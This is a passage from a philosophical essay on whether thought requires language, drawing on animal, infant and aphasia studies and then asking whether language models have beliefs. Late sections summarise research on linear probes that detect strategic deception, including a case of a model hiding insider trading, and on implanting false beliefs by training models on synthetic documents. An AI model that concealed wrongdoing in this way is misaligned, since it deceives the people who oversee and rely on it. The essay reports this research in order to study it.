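Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, tested these proposals by letting chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo reconsider a choice. The experimenter put a grape under one of two cups, either in full view or behind a screen. After the chimpanzee chose a cup, the experimenter replaced the other cup with half a grape and let the chimpanzee choose again. A chimpanzee that treated its guess as a fact would keep its cup equally often whether or not it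 had seen the grape being hidden. But on average the nine chimpanzees took the half grape in about 11% of trials when they had seen the hiding and in about 53% when they had not. A guess between two cups is also worth half a grape on average, so 53% is close to what a rational chooser would do.

A second experiment tested whether the chimpanzees had learned to be cautious whenever they saw a screen. The experimenter always used the screen but put out either one cup or two, and the chimpanzees again took the half grape more often when there were two.

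In the final version, the experimenter showed them what was under the cup they had *not* chosen before offering the half grape. If that cup was empty, they gave up their own cup in about 13% of trials. If it had held the grape, they gave it up in about 71%. What they saw under one cup therefore changed what they expected under the other, which should not happen if "maybe left" and "maybe right" are separate thoughts. (An earlier version had produced a clear difference only in its first session. In that version the half grape lay where the discarded cup had stood, which may have confused the chimpanzees.)

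This is good evidence against the minimal model and the "maybe" reading, at least for chimpanzees in tasks with two cups. But it does not favour Burge over Rescorla, because, as Jones and Call acknowledge, the chimpanzees may have raised or lowered a probability rather than deduced anything.

### Four cups

In 2016, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey published a harder test for children. Call the cups A, B, C and D. The experimenter hides one sticker under A or B and another under C or D, then shows that A is empty. There must be a sticker under B, while C and D each have an even chance. How often a child or an animal picks B depends on how it treats the cups:

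| How it treats the cups | How often it picks B |
|---|---|
| It treats the three remaining cups alike | One time in three |
| It guesses one place for each sticker and takes both guesses for facts | Half the time |
| It estimates probabilities and chooses in proportion to them | Half the time |
| It estimates probabilities and takes the likeliest cup | Always |
| It deduces that there is a sticker under B | Always |

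The first guesser in the table's second row becomes sure of B and of one other, either C or D, and picks between those two at random. In the next row, B, C and D have probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, so a guesser that chooses in proportion to them picks B half the time. An animal can therefore pick B more than one time in three without deducing anything, and it could even get a perfect score by weighing probabilities well.

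In Mody and Carey's study, three-year-olds picked B well above chance, while younger children picked it about half the time. Shalini Gautam and colleagues later found that even children of two and a half picked it in 72% of trials. They also added trials with a sticker under A, which leaves B empty, so the child should try C or D. Children did not do this reliably until age five. All these children could speak, so their success is not evidence of deduction without language.

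The animal results matter more for that question, and they are mixed. Engelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Do chimpanzees reason logically*, gave sixteen chimpanzees versions with two, three and four cups. The chimpanzees passed with two. With three, one cup was certain to hold food and a second piece was under one of the other two, but they chose the certain cup only 51% of the time. With four cups in two pairs, they picked B, the cup paired with A, in 48% of the trials in which A was empty. When A had held food, they moved to the other pair in 85% of trials, whereas random choice would give 67%.

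An animal that chose in proportion to probabilities would score 50%, 50% and 100% on these three measures. The chimpanzees came close to that, and Engelmann and colleagues favour explanations that don't involve deduction. They also suggest that a chimpanzee may keep in mind one broad location for each piece of food and pick between the two locations at random, however many cups each contains. The wagers are evidence against this suggestion, because chimpanzees who compared a single cup with half a grape valued a certain cup more highly than an uncertain one.

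#### Baboons, other apes and a parrot

Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues adapted the four-cup test for olive baboons in 2021. In their version, the baboon itself turned over one cup and then chose another. Four of nine baboons passed the preliminary tests. When the first cup was empty, these four chose the other cup in the pair more often than chance predicts, and two of them did so more than half the time. But when the first cup held food, the three that had individually succeeded chose at random among the remaining cups instead of moving to the other pair. Gautam and colleagues asked in a commentary whether monkeys understand an "or" that rules out both options being true.

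Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, point out a further problem with letting an animal search for itself. An animal that picks its first cup at random and then takes a neighbouring one will stay within the pair 75% of the time without thinking about the food. This habit could inflate the baboons' score after an empty first cup. It cannot be the whole explanation, because an animal with this habit would stay within the pair just as often after finding food, and the baboons did not.

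Jones and Call gave both versions to nineteen apes of four species. When the experimenter removed an empty cup, the apes chose the other cup in that pair about 40% of the time, only a little above the one in three expected by chance. One five-year-old orangutan did far better in the version where she searched for herself. She moved to the other pair in about 8% of trials after finding an empty cup and in about 90% after finding food.

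She might have been following a simple rule: move to the other pair after finding food, and stay with the same pair after finding none. So Jones and Call added trials in which both pieces of food were in the same pair, and an ape that found one should search that pair again. They tested the nine most successful apes and six chimpanzees new to the test. The apes behaved somewhat differently in the new trials, which a fixed rule does not explain, but they no longer solved the original problem reliably. The orangutan found the first piece every time in the new trials, but sometimes then moved to the empty pair, as she would if she were following the rule.

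Jones and Call conclude that the four-cup test may demand too much memory and self-control to be a good measure of reasoning in apes. This is plausible, because many of the same apes had passed their two-cup wagering test, and it makes failure with four cups weak evidence that apes cannot deduce. They also explain the apes' limits partly by calling deductive reasoning "an entirely language-based concept", which is less convincing because the experiments are meant to test whether deduction needs language. If deduction were linguistic by definition, no ape could pass any test of it.

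The best result with four cups comes from Griffin, a Grey parrot. *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* reports that he passed the three-cup and four-cup tests, performing at least as well as young children. He is only one parrot, though, and an unusual one, because Irene Pepperberg and her colleagues had spent many years teaching him English words for objects, shapes and colours. His success is a problem for Davidson, by whose standard he lacks a language. Frege could say that the symbols Griffin learned helped him, as he could about the chimpanzees that learned signs for "same" and "different".

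### Chimpanzees and conflicting evidence

In the cup tests an ape gets one decisive clue. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested what chimpanzees do when one clue points to one box and another points elsewhere. They ran five experiments at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees.

In the first experiment, a chimpanzee either saw food through a window in a box, which was strong evidence, or heard something rattle inside, which was weak evidence. It chose a box, received the other kind of clue about the other box, and chose again. Chimpanzees usually switched if they heard the rattle first and then saw food in the other box, but usually kept their choice if they saw the food first and then heard the other box rattle. An animal that always followed the latest clue would have switched in both cases. *Rational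 Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a 2026 conference abstract on this research, reports that with fifteen chimpanzees, the difference between the two orders was statistically significant in both the first experiment (χ² = 14.03, p < .001) and the second (χ² = 20.52, p < .001).

The chimpanzees cannot have been ranking the senses in a fixed order, because the same sound counted for less than the sight of an apple but more than the sight of crumbs. Superinteressante's *Macacos racionais?* reports that when the window showed only crumbs, they preferred the box that rattled.

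The third experiment added a box for which the chimpanzees had no evidence, and the experimenter then removed the box with the strongest evidence. According to ScienceAlert, most chimpanzees chose the box with weak evidence over the one with none, so they had evidently remembered a clue they had not acted on. This is hard to reconcile with the minimal model, in which the animal keeps only its current guess. A fourth experiment compared repeating an old clue with giving a new one. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that the chimpanzees were sensitive to the amount of evidence as well as its kind.

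Engelmann, one of the researchers, said in an interview quoted in Briefly's *The evolution of rationality* that the animals followed the evidence in about 80% of cases, and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern. Nautilus reports a slightly lower rate, with rational choices two or three times as common as irrational ones.

#### When a rattle turns out to be a stone

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* tested whether chimpanzees change their choices when the evidence for them is undermined. In one version, a chimpanzee hears a rattle from a box and chooses it. The experimenter then takes out either a stone, which would explain the rattle, or a leaf, which would not. In a visual version, the chimpanzee sees what looks like an apple through blurry glass, and the experimenter then reveals either a picture of an apple glued to a screen or a clear screen. Philosophers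 call the stone and the picture undermining defeaters, because they remove a reason for believing something without directly supporting an alternative. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after a defeater (χ² = 16.27, p < .001), whether the clue was a sound or a sight.

An animal that remembered only its conclusion, that the food is in this box, would have no reason to care about the stone. The chimpanzee has to connect the stone with the noise it heard earlier. Schleihauf and colleagues go further, concluding that chimpanzees represent their evidence explicitly and evaluate it in "a reflective process". In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Engelmann says it is very hard to explain their behaviour without some notion of reflection.

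A calculation with invented figures suggests that it is not quite so hard. Suppose that food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, that food in the first box would always rattle, and that there is a one in ten chance of a stone there, which would rattle too. The first box rattles. The probability that it contains the food is then:

P(food | rattle) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91

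When the stone comes out, the rattle is no longer a sign of food, because the stone would have caused it anyway, and the probability falls back to 0.5. A leaf would not have caused the rattle, so the probability stays at 0.91. An animal that kept track of these probabilities would switch more often after the stone than after the leaf, as the chimpanzees did. It would have to remember the noise and represent what causes what. But noises and stones are things in the world, so the animal could think about them without thinking about its own beliefs or its reasons for them.

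An earlier study of hesitation gives stronger support for reflection. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes how Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues showed chimpanzees and children two boxes whose windows contained lenses, so that a treat looked larger from one side than from another. After the participants chose a box, the experimenter turned both boxes round. If the new view contradicted the old one, apes and five-year-olds tended to look in from above before choosing again, while three-year-olds did not. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that participants first checked where they had originally believed the better treat to be. This looks like checking whether they were right, but it may also be that two equally strong clues left the apes uncertain and that uncertainty makes apes look again.

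Chimpanzees may also take other animals' opinions into account, though the evidence conflicts. In O'Madagain's study, they ignored a partner that disagreed with them. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports a newer experiment in which 22 chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only a competitor had evidence than when only they did. The effect was only just significant (p = .043), so the experiment needs repeating.

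So far, success with undermined evidence does not extend to every species or task. *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025) reports a study of dogs, pigs and two-year-old children in which one person reliably indicated where a reward was and another was right only half the time. When both people then used a new signal, neither the children nor the animals became selectively warier of the unreliable one. Adults did respond selectively in a follow-up study, *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*. Learning over many trials that a person is unreliable is harder than seeing a stone come out of a box. Two-year-olds also plainly have beliefs, so failing this test cannot show that dogs and pigs lack them.

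None of these experiments shows what form the chimpanzees' mental states take. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds and did not work on the 2025 study, told Scientific American that chimpanzees may think mostly in pictures. A picture of an apple in a box, with a level of confidence attached, would be enough to pass most of the tests. Burge would need evidence that a chimpanzee can use a concept such as food without applying it to anything, which the experimenters were not looking for.

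### Infants

Infants who cannot yet speak seem to reason by exclusion too. In a 2018 study by Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues, infants of 12 and 19 months watched films of two objects with identical tops, such as a toy dinosaur and a flower. A screen hid both objects, and a cup scooped one up so that only its top was visible. When the film revealed the dinosaur behind the screen, the object in the cup had to be the flower. Infants looked longer if the cup turned out to hold another dinosaur. Their pupils also widened when they could first have worked out what was in the cup, before they saw it.

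The widening of the infants' pupils is better evidence than their looking times, because it suggests mental activity at the point where an inference would help. But pupils widen during many kinds of mental effort, so this does not show whether the infants used anything like "or" and "not".

Leahy and Carey would say that the infants guessed what was in the cup and guessed again if they were wrong. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* has an answer to this. In that study, infants saw a person reach for a hidden object that they could identify only by elimination, and then had to learn from several such scenes which object the person liked. A guesser's first guess is right half the time. If it guesses afresh after each mistake, it will be right in half of the remaining cases, which makes three quarters in all:

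0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

Such an infant would think the person chose a different object one time in four. Earlier research had found that this much inconsistency stops infants from attributing a preference, yet the infants in this study did attribute one. An infant could be right every time by always switching to the other object after a mistake, but reliably moving to the one remaining possibility is already very close to inference by exclusion.

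Testing whether children can reason this way about any subject is harder before they talk. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, gave 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years three different problems: learning a new word, learning a fact about a person and finding the winner of a race. In all three, the toddlers considered and rejected the alternatives before settling on an answer. Aguilera finds this kind of generality across subjects missing in apes. Toddlers of that age have little experience with logical words, but they already speak, so we cannot tell from this study whether the generality comes before language or with it.

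Twelve-month-old infants often understand a few words, so a defender of the language requirement can reply, as Davidson could to the false-belief tests, that they already have some language. The reply is weaker here because knowing the words "milk" and "dog" does not obviously help an infant work out what is in a cup.

### Adults who have lost language

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, most often a stroke on the left side. In severe cases people can neither produce nor follow sentences. If reasoning consisted of silent speech, these people should be unable to reason.

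Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia in 2005. The men could no longer reliably use grammar to tell whether a sentence described a man killing a lion or a lion killing a man. But they could still do calculations in which order matters, such as 12 − 5 and 5 − 12, and calculations with brackets. In 2025, Hope Kean, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues reported that people with severe aphasia also did well on tests of logical reasoning, both in finding a rule that fits some examples and in drawing conclusions from premises.

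Brain scans of healthy adults also suggest that some reasoning does not rely on the brain's language areas. Functional magnetic resonance imaging measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. Researchers first locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences with activity when they read lists of meaningless syllables. Fedorenko and colleagues showed in 2011 that these areas respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or to tasks that tax working memory. In 2009, Martin Monti and colleagues compared logical inferences, which depended on words such as "if" and "not", with inferences about whether two differently built sentences described the same event. The logical inferences mainly engaged regions outside the language areas, even though people had read the premises as sentences. Kean and colleagues likewise found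 that logical reasoning did not engage the language areas.

A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it, and an area that shows little activity might still be necessary. Studies of patients with brain damage can help test whether it is. In 2018, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues combined the two approaches by studying people with damage in various parts of the brain. Damage to a network that is active during many kinds of difficult task predicted lower scores on problem-solving tests, but damage to the language areas did not.

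Some findings do link reasoning to language. Juliana Baldo and colleagues reported in 2005 that among stroke patients, those with worse language also did worse at a card-sorting task that required them to discover a rule. Healthy people did worse at a similar task when they had to keep repeating a word aloud. A large stroke often damages neighbouring brain areas as well, which could explain the patients' results even if reasoning doesn't depend on language. The healthy people's results suggest that talking to oneself helps with some problems. Neither finding refutes the evidence from people with severe aphasia who reason well, since one clear case of reasoning without working language shows that it is possible.

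The more serious objection is that these adults once had language. They learned to count, argue and explain themselves in words, and language may have built abilities that could later work without it. The patients' cases show that adults do not need language *while* they reason, but they do not show that anyone could have learned to reason without it.

The objection forces a change in the language requirement, because it would be absurd to say that someone who has entirely lost language believes nothing. (Few real patients have lost it this completely, since many still understand some single words.) The requirement must therefore be that a believer has a language *or once had one*. Davidson could accept that, because he held that what people's thoughts are about depends partly on their history. But the revised requirement needs an argument about how beliefs first arise, and his arguments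 about interpreting others and being surprised concern what a believer can do now.

Deaf adults who grew up without access to a sign language come closer to the case the objection requires. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four such people in Nicaragua, who communicated with their families through gestures they had invented. They had jobs and handled money, and nobody would doubt that they had beliefs. But when they had to match the number of objects in a set or show it on their fingers, they were accurate only up to about three and approximate after that. Frege might have predicted this for a subject in which we can keep a thought in mind only by using symbols. These cases do not settle the dispute with Davidson, because the adults' relatives understood some of their gestures, and he could count that as a beginning of language.

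## Language models and the tests for thought drawn from language

It is an open question whether the deaf adults in Nicaragua had a language. Language models write fluent text on almost any subject, and the open question is instead whether they believe any of it.

Even if only language users can think, some language users may not think, so a philosopher can accept the language requirement and still deny that language models think. On Roskies's reading, Davidson held that language is sufficient for thought as well as necessary, but he set a demanding standard for having a language. To apply any of these views to a machine, we need to know what the view requires beyond well-formed sentences.

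### Producing a sentence and judging a thought

Frege also demands the ability to grasp a thought and judge it to be true. A child who recites a poem in a language she does not know does neither. An actor may grasp the thought his line expresses without judging it to be true. In his 1918 essay, Frege says that an actor who speaks a declarative sentence on stage asserts nothing, just as stage thunder is not real thunder.

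Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, uses Frege's and Russell's theories to ask what a model's words and sentences could mean. He starts from how a model works. It breaks a text into units, roughly words, and assigns a probability to each unit given the ones before it. The probability of the whole text is the product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

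To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

These probabilities measure how well a word continues the text, but they are easy to mistake for degrees of belief. Suppose a text says that there is food under one of two cups. After "The food is under the cup on the", a model might give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each. If the text adds that the left-hand cup is empty, the probability of "right" might rise to 0.97. That looks like the dog at the fork revising its probabilities after sniffing one path. But if the last sentence instead begins "Tom, who is always wrong, says that the food is under the cup on the", then "left" becomes more likely, although the food has not moved. A model that handles both sentences correctly may well be keeping track of where the food is, but we would have to find that out in some other way.

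Developers also train models after this stage, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems, so models no longer learn only to imitate text. Frege would still ask whether a system that produces a true sentence takes it to be true. The nearest he came to a test was his view that any thinker must be disposed to accept the simplest logical truths, if only implicitly. A current model would do well on that test, but Frege offered it only as a necessary condition for thinking.

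### What Davidson asked of a speaker

Davidson's doubts about Malcolm's dog do not apply to a language model. A model can write at length about soil, leaves and firewood, and can reason about the oldest tree in sight without assuming that this tree is the one the cat climbed last time. Its output is also easy to interpret as mostly true and coherent.

Davidson also required a believer to grasp that it can be wrong. A model will write "I made a mistake" when a user corrects it, as someone who had noticed a false belief would. But these words usually follow a correction in human conversation, so a model could have learned to produce them without noticing any mistake.

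Davidson's demand for shared causes is the hardest for a model to meet. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy greets his friends and seems to write philosophy in English. Davidson denied that it means anything by its words or has any thoughts, because it never learned those words in the presence of the things they stand for. In a 1990 essay he made a related objection to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether machines think by exchanging typed messages with them. He argued that a judge needs to know how the machine's words are connected with things in the world, and that such a conversation hides this. So although Davidson held that language suffices for thought, his view does not imply that a fluent program thinks. Unlike the swamp creature, a model has a history that connects it, through the people who wrote its training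 text, with the things they wrote about. Whether that is the right kind of connection is a question about reference and perception.

### Burge on speech as a sign of mind

Burge gives speech a different role. He denies that thought requires language but regards intelligible speech as good evidence of thought. His argument comes from "Content Preservation" (1993), an essay about why we may believe what other people tell us. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, summarises it in three steps:

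1. An intelligible assertion is a sign that it comes from a rational source.
2. That a source is rational is a sign that what it presents as true is true.
3. So an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth.

All these signs are defeasible, meaning that further information can cancel them. Only the inference from speech to a rational source matters for whether something thinks. Burge supports this inference by contrasting words with perceptions. A perception of red is what it is partly because of its causal relations to red things, but the sound "red" has no such natural tie to the colour. Something has to connect words with what they are about, and Burge writes, "Crudely speaking, it involves a mind" (quoted in Graham 2018, *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*). A source that expresses propositions must therefore belong to a system that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons. Graham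 remarks that the argument, which does not mention human beings, would apply equally to a Martian or an intelligent blob.

Inferring truth from rationality is more doubtful, since a rational speaker may have good reason to lie. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth, whatever the speaker's interests. Graham objects that something can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, a rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger even if most of its alarms are false. If Graham is right, a speaker's rationality gives us less reason to trust them, but their speech may still show that they are rational.

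Burge originally thought that a listener could sometimes be entitled to accept an assertion on purely rational grounds, with perception only triggering the listener's understanding of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later came to see this part of the theory as a large mistake, because the listener depends on perceiving the words. According to Graham, he kept the claim that reason itself explains why testimony is reliable, so his theory still linked speech to rational sources.

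### Computer proof and other minds

Burge applied his theory to machines in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). His example was the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in the 1970s by reducing the problem to 1,834 cases and having a computer check them. No person could survey the whole calculation, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental, since anyone who accepts the theorem relies on evidence that computers work.

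Burge disagreed. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step. Her grounds for that step are still the mathematical reasons, which her memory keeps available. She does not infer the step from tests of her memory. Burge thought the computer played a similar part for Appel and Haken, since it carried out reasoning they had designed. He called such aids resources for reason, and held that we may accept what they deliver unless we have grounds for doubt.

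The printout was intelligible and reasonable to believe, but we need not suppose that a 1970s computer believed the theorem. The reasoning behind the printout was Appel and Haken's. Burge's principle therefore has to be read as saying that there is a mind somewhere behind an intelligible assertion, though it need not be in the device that produced it. This fits Graham's point that we can learn from understanding an assertion that someone made it, because every assertion has an asserter, but we have to look elsewhere to find out who.

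A language model differs from Appel and Haken's program because nobody designed its method of answering. Developers design the training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers, but they usually cannot say what steps led the model to an answer, even though they can inspect those numbers. We therefore cannot accept a model's answer as the product of our own reasoning carried out by machine. If the model writes out a proof, though, a mathematician or a simple proof-checking program can check each step. Our grounds for accepting the theorem then do not depend on what kind of thing wrote the proof, so the proof is rather poor evidence about whether its writer has a mind.

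### Does training on human text cancel the sign?

Graham describes Burge's view that we understand familiar sentences automatically, and that we hear an indicative sentence as an assertion unless something indicates otherwise. This would explain why a chatbot's answers seem to come from someone, but it does not show that they do.

On Burge's account, we are entitled to rely on a capacity because it is reliable in normal conditions, which are roughly the conditions in which we acquired it. We acquired our ability to understand speech among people. Someone who unknowingly talks to a chatbot has left those conditions, but she is still entitled to take its words at face value unless something makes her suspicious. A user who knows how the chatbot was made is in a different position. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys how we decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that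 chatbots present a new challenge.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the training matters. Suppose we begin by giving a machine a one in ten chance of being a thinker, and suppose that any thinker would write intelligibly. If a machine that does not think had only a one in a million chance of doing so, its writing would make us almost certain that it thinks:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.99999

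But if training on human text gives an unthinking machine an even chance of writing intelligibly, the result is very different:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

If a model's fluency can be explained by imitation of its training text, the fluency is no longer a reason to think that the model has a mind, but the explanation is not a reason to think that it lacks one. Similarly, the stone in the chimpanzee's box explained the rattle but did not show that the box held no food.

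One reply is that children also learn to speak from other people, and we still count their speech as evidence of thought. The comparison has some force, but we have plenty of other evidence that children think. They want things before they can name them, and their words fit what they are looking at and reaching for.

A better reply is that imitation explains only some of what models write. It easily explains a familiar remark about the weather, but less easily explains a correct solution to a problem nobody had solved before, and language models now produce some of those. The further a result goes beyond the training text, the more of it the machine must have worked out itself. A weaker inference from speech to mind therefore still holds, based on what a model can work out and very little on its fluency. But solving a new problem does not show that the solver has beliefs, just as passing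 the four-cup test would not show how a parrot passed it.

If the meaning of a language model's words depends on a mind other than the model's, it is hard to say whose. No author of the training text wrote the model's sentence, and the developers have probably never thought about its subject. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes that a model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false derivatively, through the intentions with which people designed it. Similarly, a railway company that installs an automatic announcer intends passengers to rely on sentences that no employee has composed, and we call an announcement false if the train does not come. Such an account keeps Burge's link between speech and minds without attributing a mind to the model.

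Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have them. If they are right, the text is not intelligible speech, so there is nothing to explain and Burge's argument does not apply. But someone who thinks that models have beliefs will probably credit them with intentions too. The argument depends on denying that models have intentions, and sceptics about belief need separate grounds for that denial.

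### Arguments over whether models have beliefs

The most direct case for artificial belief concerns language agents, programs that give a language model a memory, goals and a way of acting. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. The program stores each agent's observations as English sentences. The model selects the important ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent started with the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there and added their suggestions to its plans.

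Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this behaviour with what different theories of belief require. Robert Stalnaker held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The party-giver has such dispositions, and a stored sentence that the party is on Valentine's Day is a good candidate for the state underlying them. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett ask whether treating something as a rational believer makes sense of its behaviour. It does here, since little else would connect the agent's many conversations. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so on his view an agent without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer.

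The Smallville agents behave more flexibly than simple habit would allow. The same stored sentence can lead an agent to seek out a neighbour or avoid him, depending on its goals, and such flexibility would also be a reason to credit a dog with beliefs. Davidson would not necessarily have to accept the agents as believers, though. He combined his theory of interpretation with requirements about error and shared causes, and shared causes are harder to find in a town that exists only as text. Supporters of the argument must also accept, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, that some of these theories imply that much simpler programs, which produce no language, have beliefs too.

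Another difficulty with Dennett's standard is that it seems to make belief depend on the interpreter. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, shares Dennett's general approach but expects many people to find Dennett's version "too interpretivist". List asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires. He adds that being made of mechanical parts does not disqualify a machine from being an agent, since cells are mindless mechanisms too.

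In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests looking for "generalized" propositional attitudes without settling whether machines have minds. These attitudes play some of the same roles as beliefs and desires but need not be mental states. A thermostat has them in a very simple form, because it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. He also counts a mouse's map of its surroundings, although the map is not structured like a sentence.

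This is a sensible way to study machines. Engineers need to know whether a system represents an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about, and they can investigate that without a theory of mind. But the category is far too wide to settle the dispute between Davidson and Burge. It includes the thermostat, the mouse and the mathematician, and Burge's theory is largely about the differences between them. He would say that we can explain everything the thermostat does without mentioning accuracy, just as he says we can for the planet's orbit.

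Chalmers also explains what evidence each theory allows. Davidson's interpreter must work out a speaker's beliefs from behaviour alone. David Lewis, who described the same task in 1974, let the interpreter use all the physical facts about the speaker. So a follower of Lewis, or anyone who thinks beliefs are internal representations, can count what happens inside a model as evidence. For a strict follower of Davidson, it matters only if it affects the model's behaviour.

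### Looking for a marker of truth

When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to sort true sentences from false ones using the activations alone. The simplest probes give each number a weight and classify the sentence as true if the weighted sum is high enough. If a model has an internal marker for the sentences it takes to be true, the marker would help with Frege's distinction, since it might be present when the model asserts something and absent when the model only plays a part.

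Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 that early probes trained on affirmative sentences often failed on negated ones. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" may be detecting something other than truth, such as how familiar the words are. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that the difference between a model's representations of true and false sentences depends partly on whether the sentence contains a negation. After allowing for this, they classified 94% of simple statements correctly. The result is relevant to Burge's requirements, because a model that handles "not" properly has to represent more than which concepts a sentence mentions.

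In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for the difference between saying something and taking it to be true. They trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as one in which the model hides insider trading. A probe set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers. Sincere and insincere speech can thus be told apart quite well from the model's internal states. The difference between those states could reflect what the model takes to be true, or it could reflect only that the model is playing a dishonest character, which an actor can do without having any opinion about what the character says.

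A marker of truth should also survive rewording, because for Frege different sentences can express the same thought. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a 2025 paper by Patrick Haller and colleagues, tested this by altering true and false statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding typing errors or rephrasing them. The tests used three probing methods on four families of models and five sets of statements. The further the wording moved from the kind of text the models had trained on, the worse the probes separated true statements from false ones. This is the strongest evidence here against treating the markers as judgements about thoughts, since they seem to depend partly on how the sentences are worded.

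### The same question in other words

A similar test uses only a model's answers. If the model believes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, it should say so however we ask the question. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing only the layout of a prompt could change the accuracy of one model, Llama 2 13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Such a model would be hard to interpret in Davidson's way, because no stable set of beliefs would fit its answers.

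Part of that instability came from the scoring. In 2025, Andong Hua and colleagues gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in twelve different formats. Many benchmarks accept an answer only in one exact form, so a correct answer worded differently counts as wrong. When the researchers used another language model to judge the answers, scores varied much less between formats. Newer models thus meet the demand for a consistent pattern of answers better than the older results suggest. But consistency doesn't prove belief, since an encyclopedia can be consistent without believing anything.

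### False beliefs and changes of mind

Davidson requires a thinker to grasp that beliefs can be wrong, and testing for that takes different questions. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one kind of question, a user says he believes something and then asks whether he believes it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

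The models probably failed here because developers train them to correct their users' mistakes, and they did so instead of answering the question. A system that could not separate what someone believes from what is true, the contrast Davidson thought every believer must grasp, should do badly whoever holds the false belief. But the newer models in the study were right about 95% of the time when the false belief belonged to a third person, compared with about 63% when it belonged to the user. GPT-4o and R1 are also well behind current models.

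Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues ran a closer parallel to the chimpanzee experiments on belief revision in a 2025 study of Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. A model chose between two answers, received advice from another model and was told how accurate that adviser was, and then chose again. The models were more likely to keep their first answer when they could still see it than when it was hidden. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that agreed with it. The models therefore responded to evidence, but also to things that have no bearing on which answer is right. People show similar biases, so these results are no reason to deny that models have beliefs, but they do show that a change of answer need not mean a model has recognised a mistake.

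### Facts that researchers implant

Chalmers distinguishes beliefs that are active at the moment from beliefs a person still has while asleep. In a neural network, the activations would carry the active beliefs, and the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would store the others. Researchers can therefore study stored beliefs by training a model on something false and seeing what else changes.

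Early results suggested that a language model could learn a fact but be able to use it in only one direction. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B", where A was a person's name and B a description. The models could produce the description from the name, but when given the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. A person who believes that Mary is Tom's mother can use the belief in either direction. By Evans's standard for concepts, these models had stored barely a thought about two people.

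Stewart Slocum and colleagues used a more thorough method in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They had a language model write many different documents that took a false claim for granted, then trained another model on them. To test how deeply the second model had absorbed the claim, they checked whether it affected reasoning several steps away, whether the model maintained it when challenged and when scrutinizing it itself, and whether probes found that the model represented it in the same way as things it already knew.

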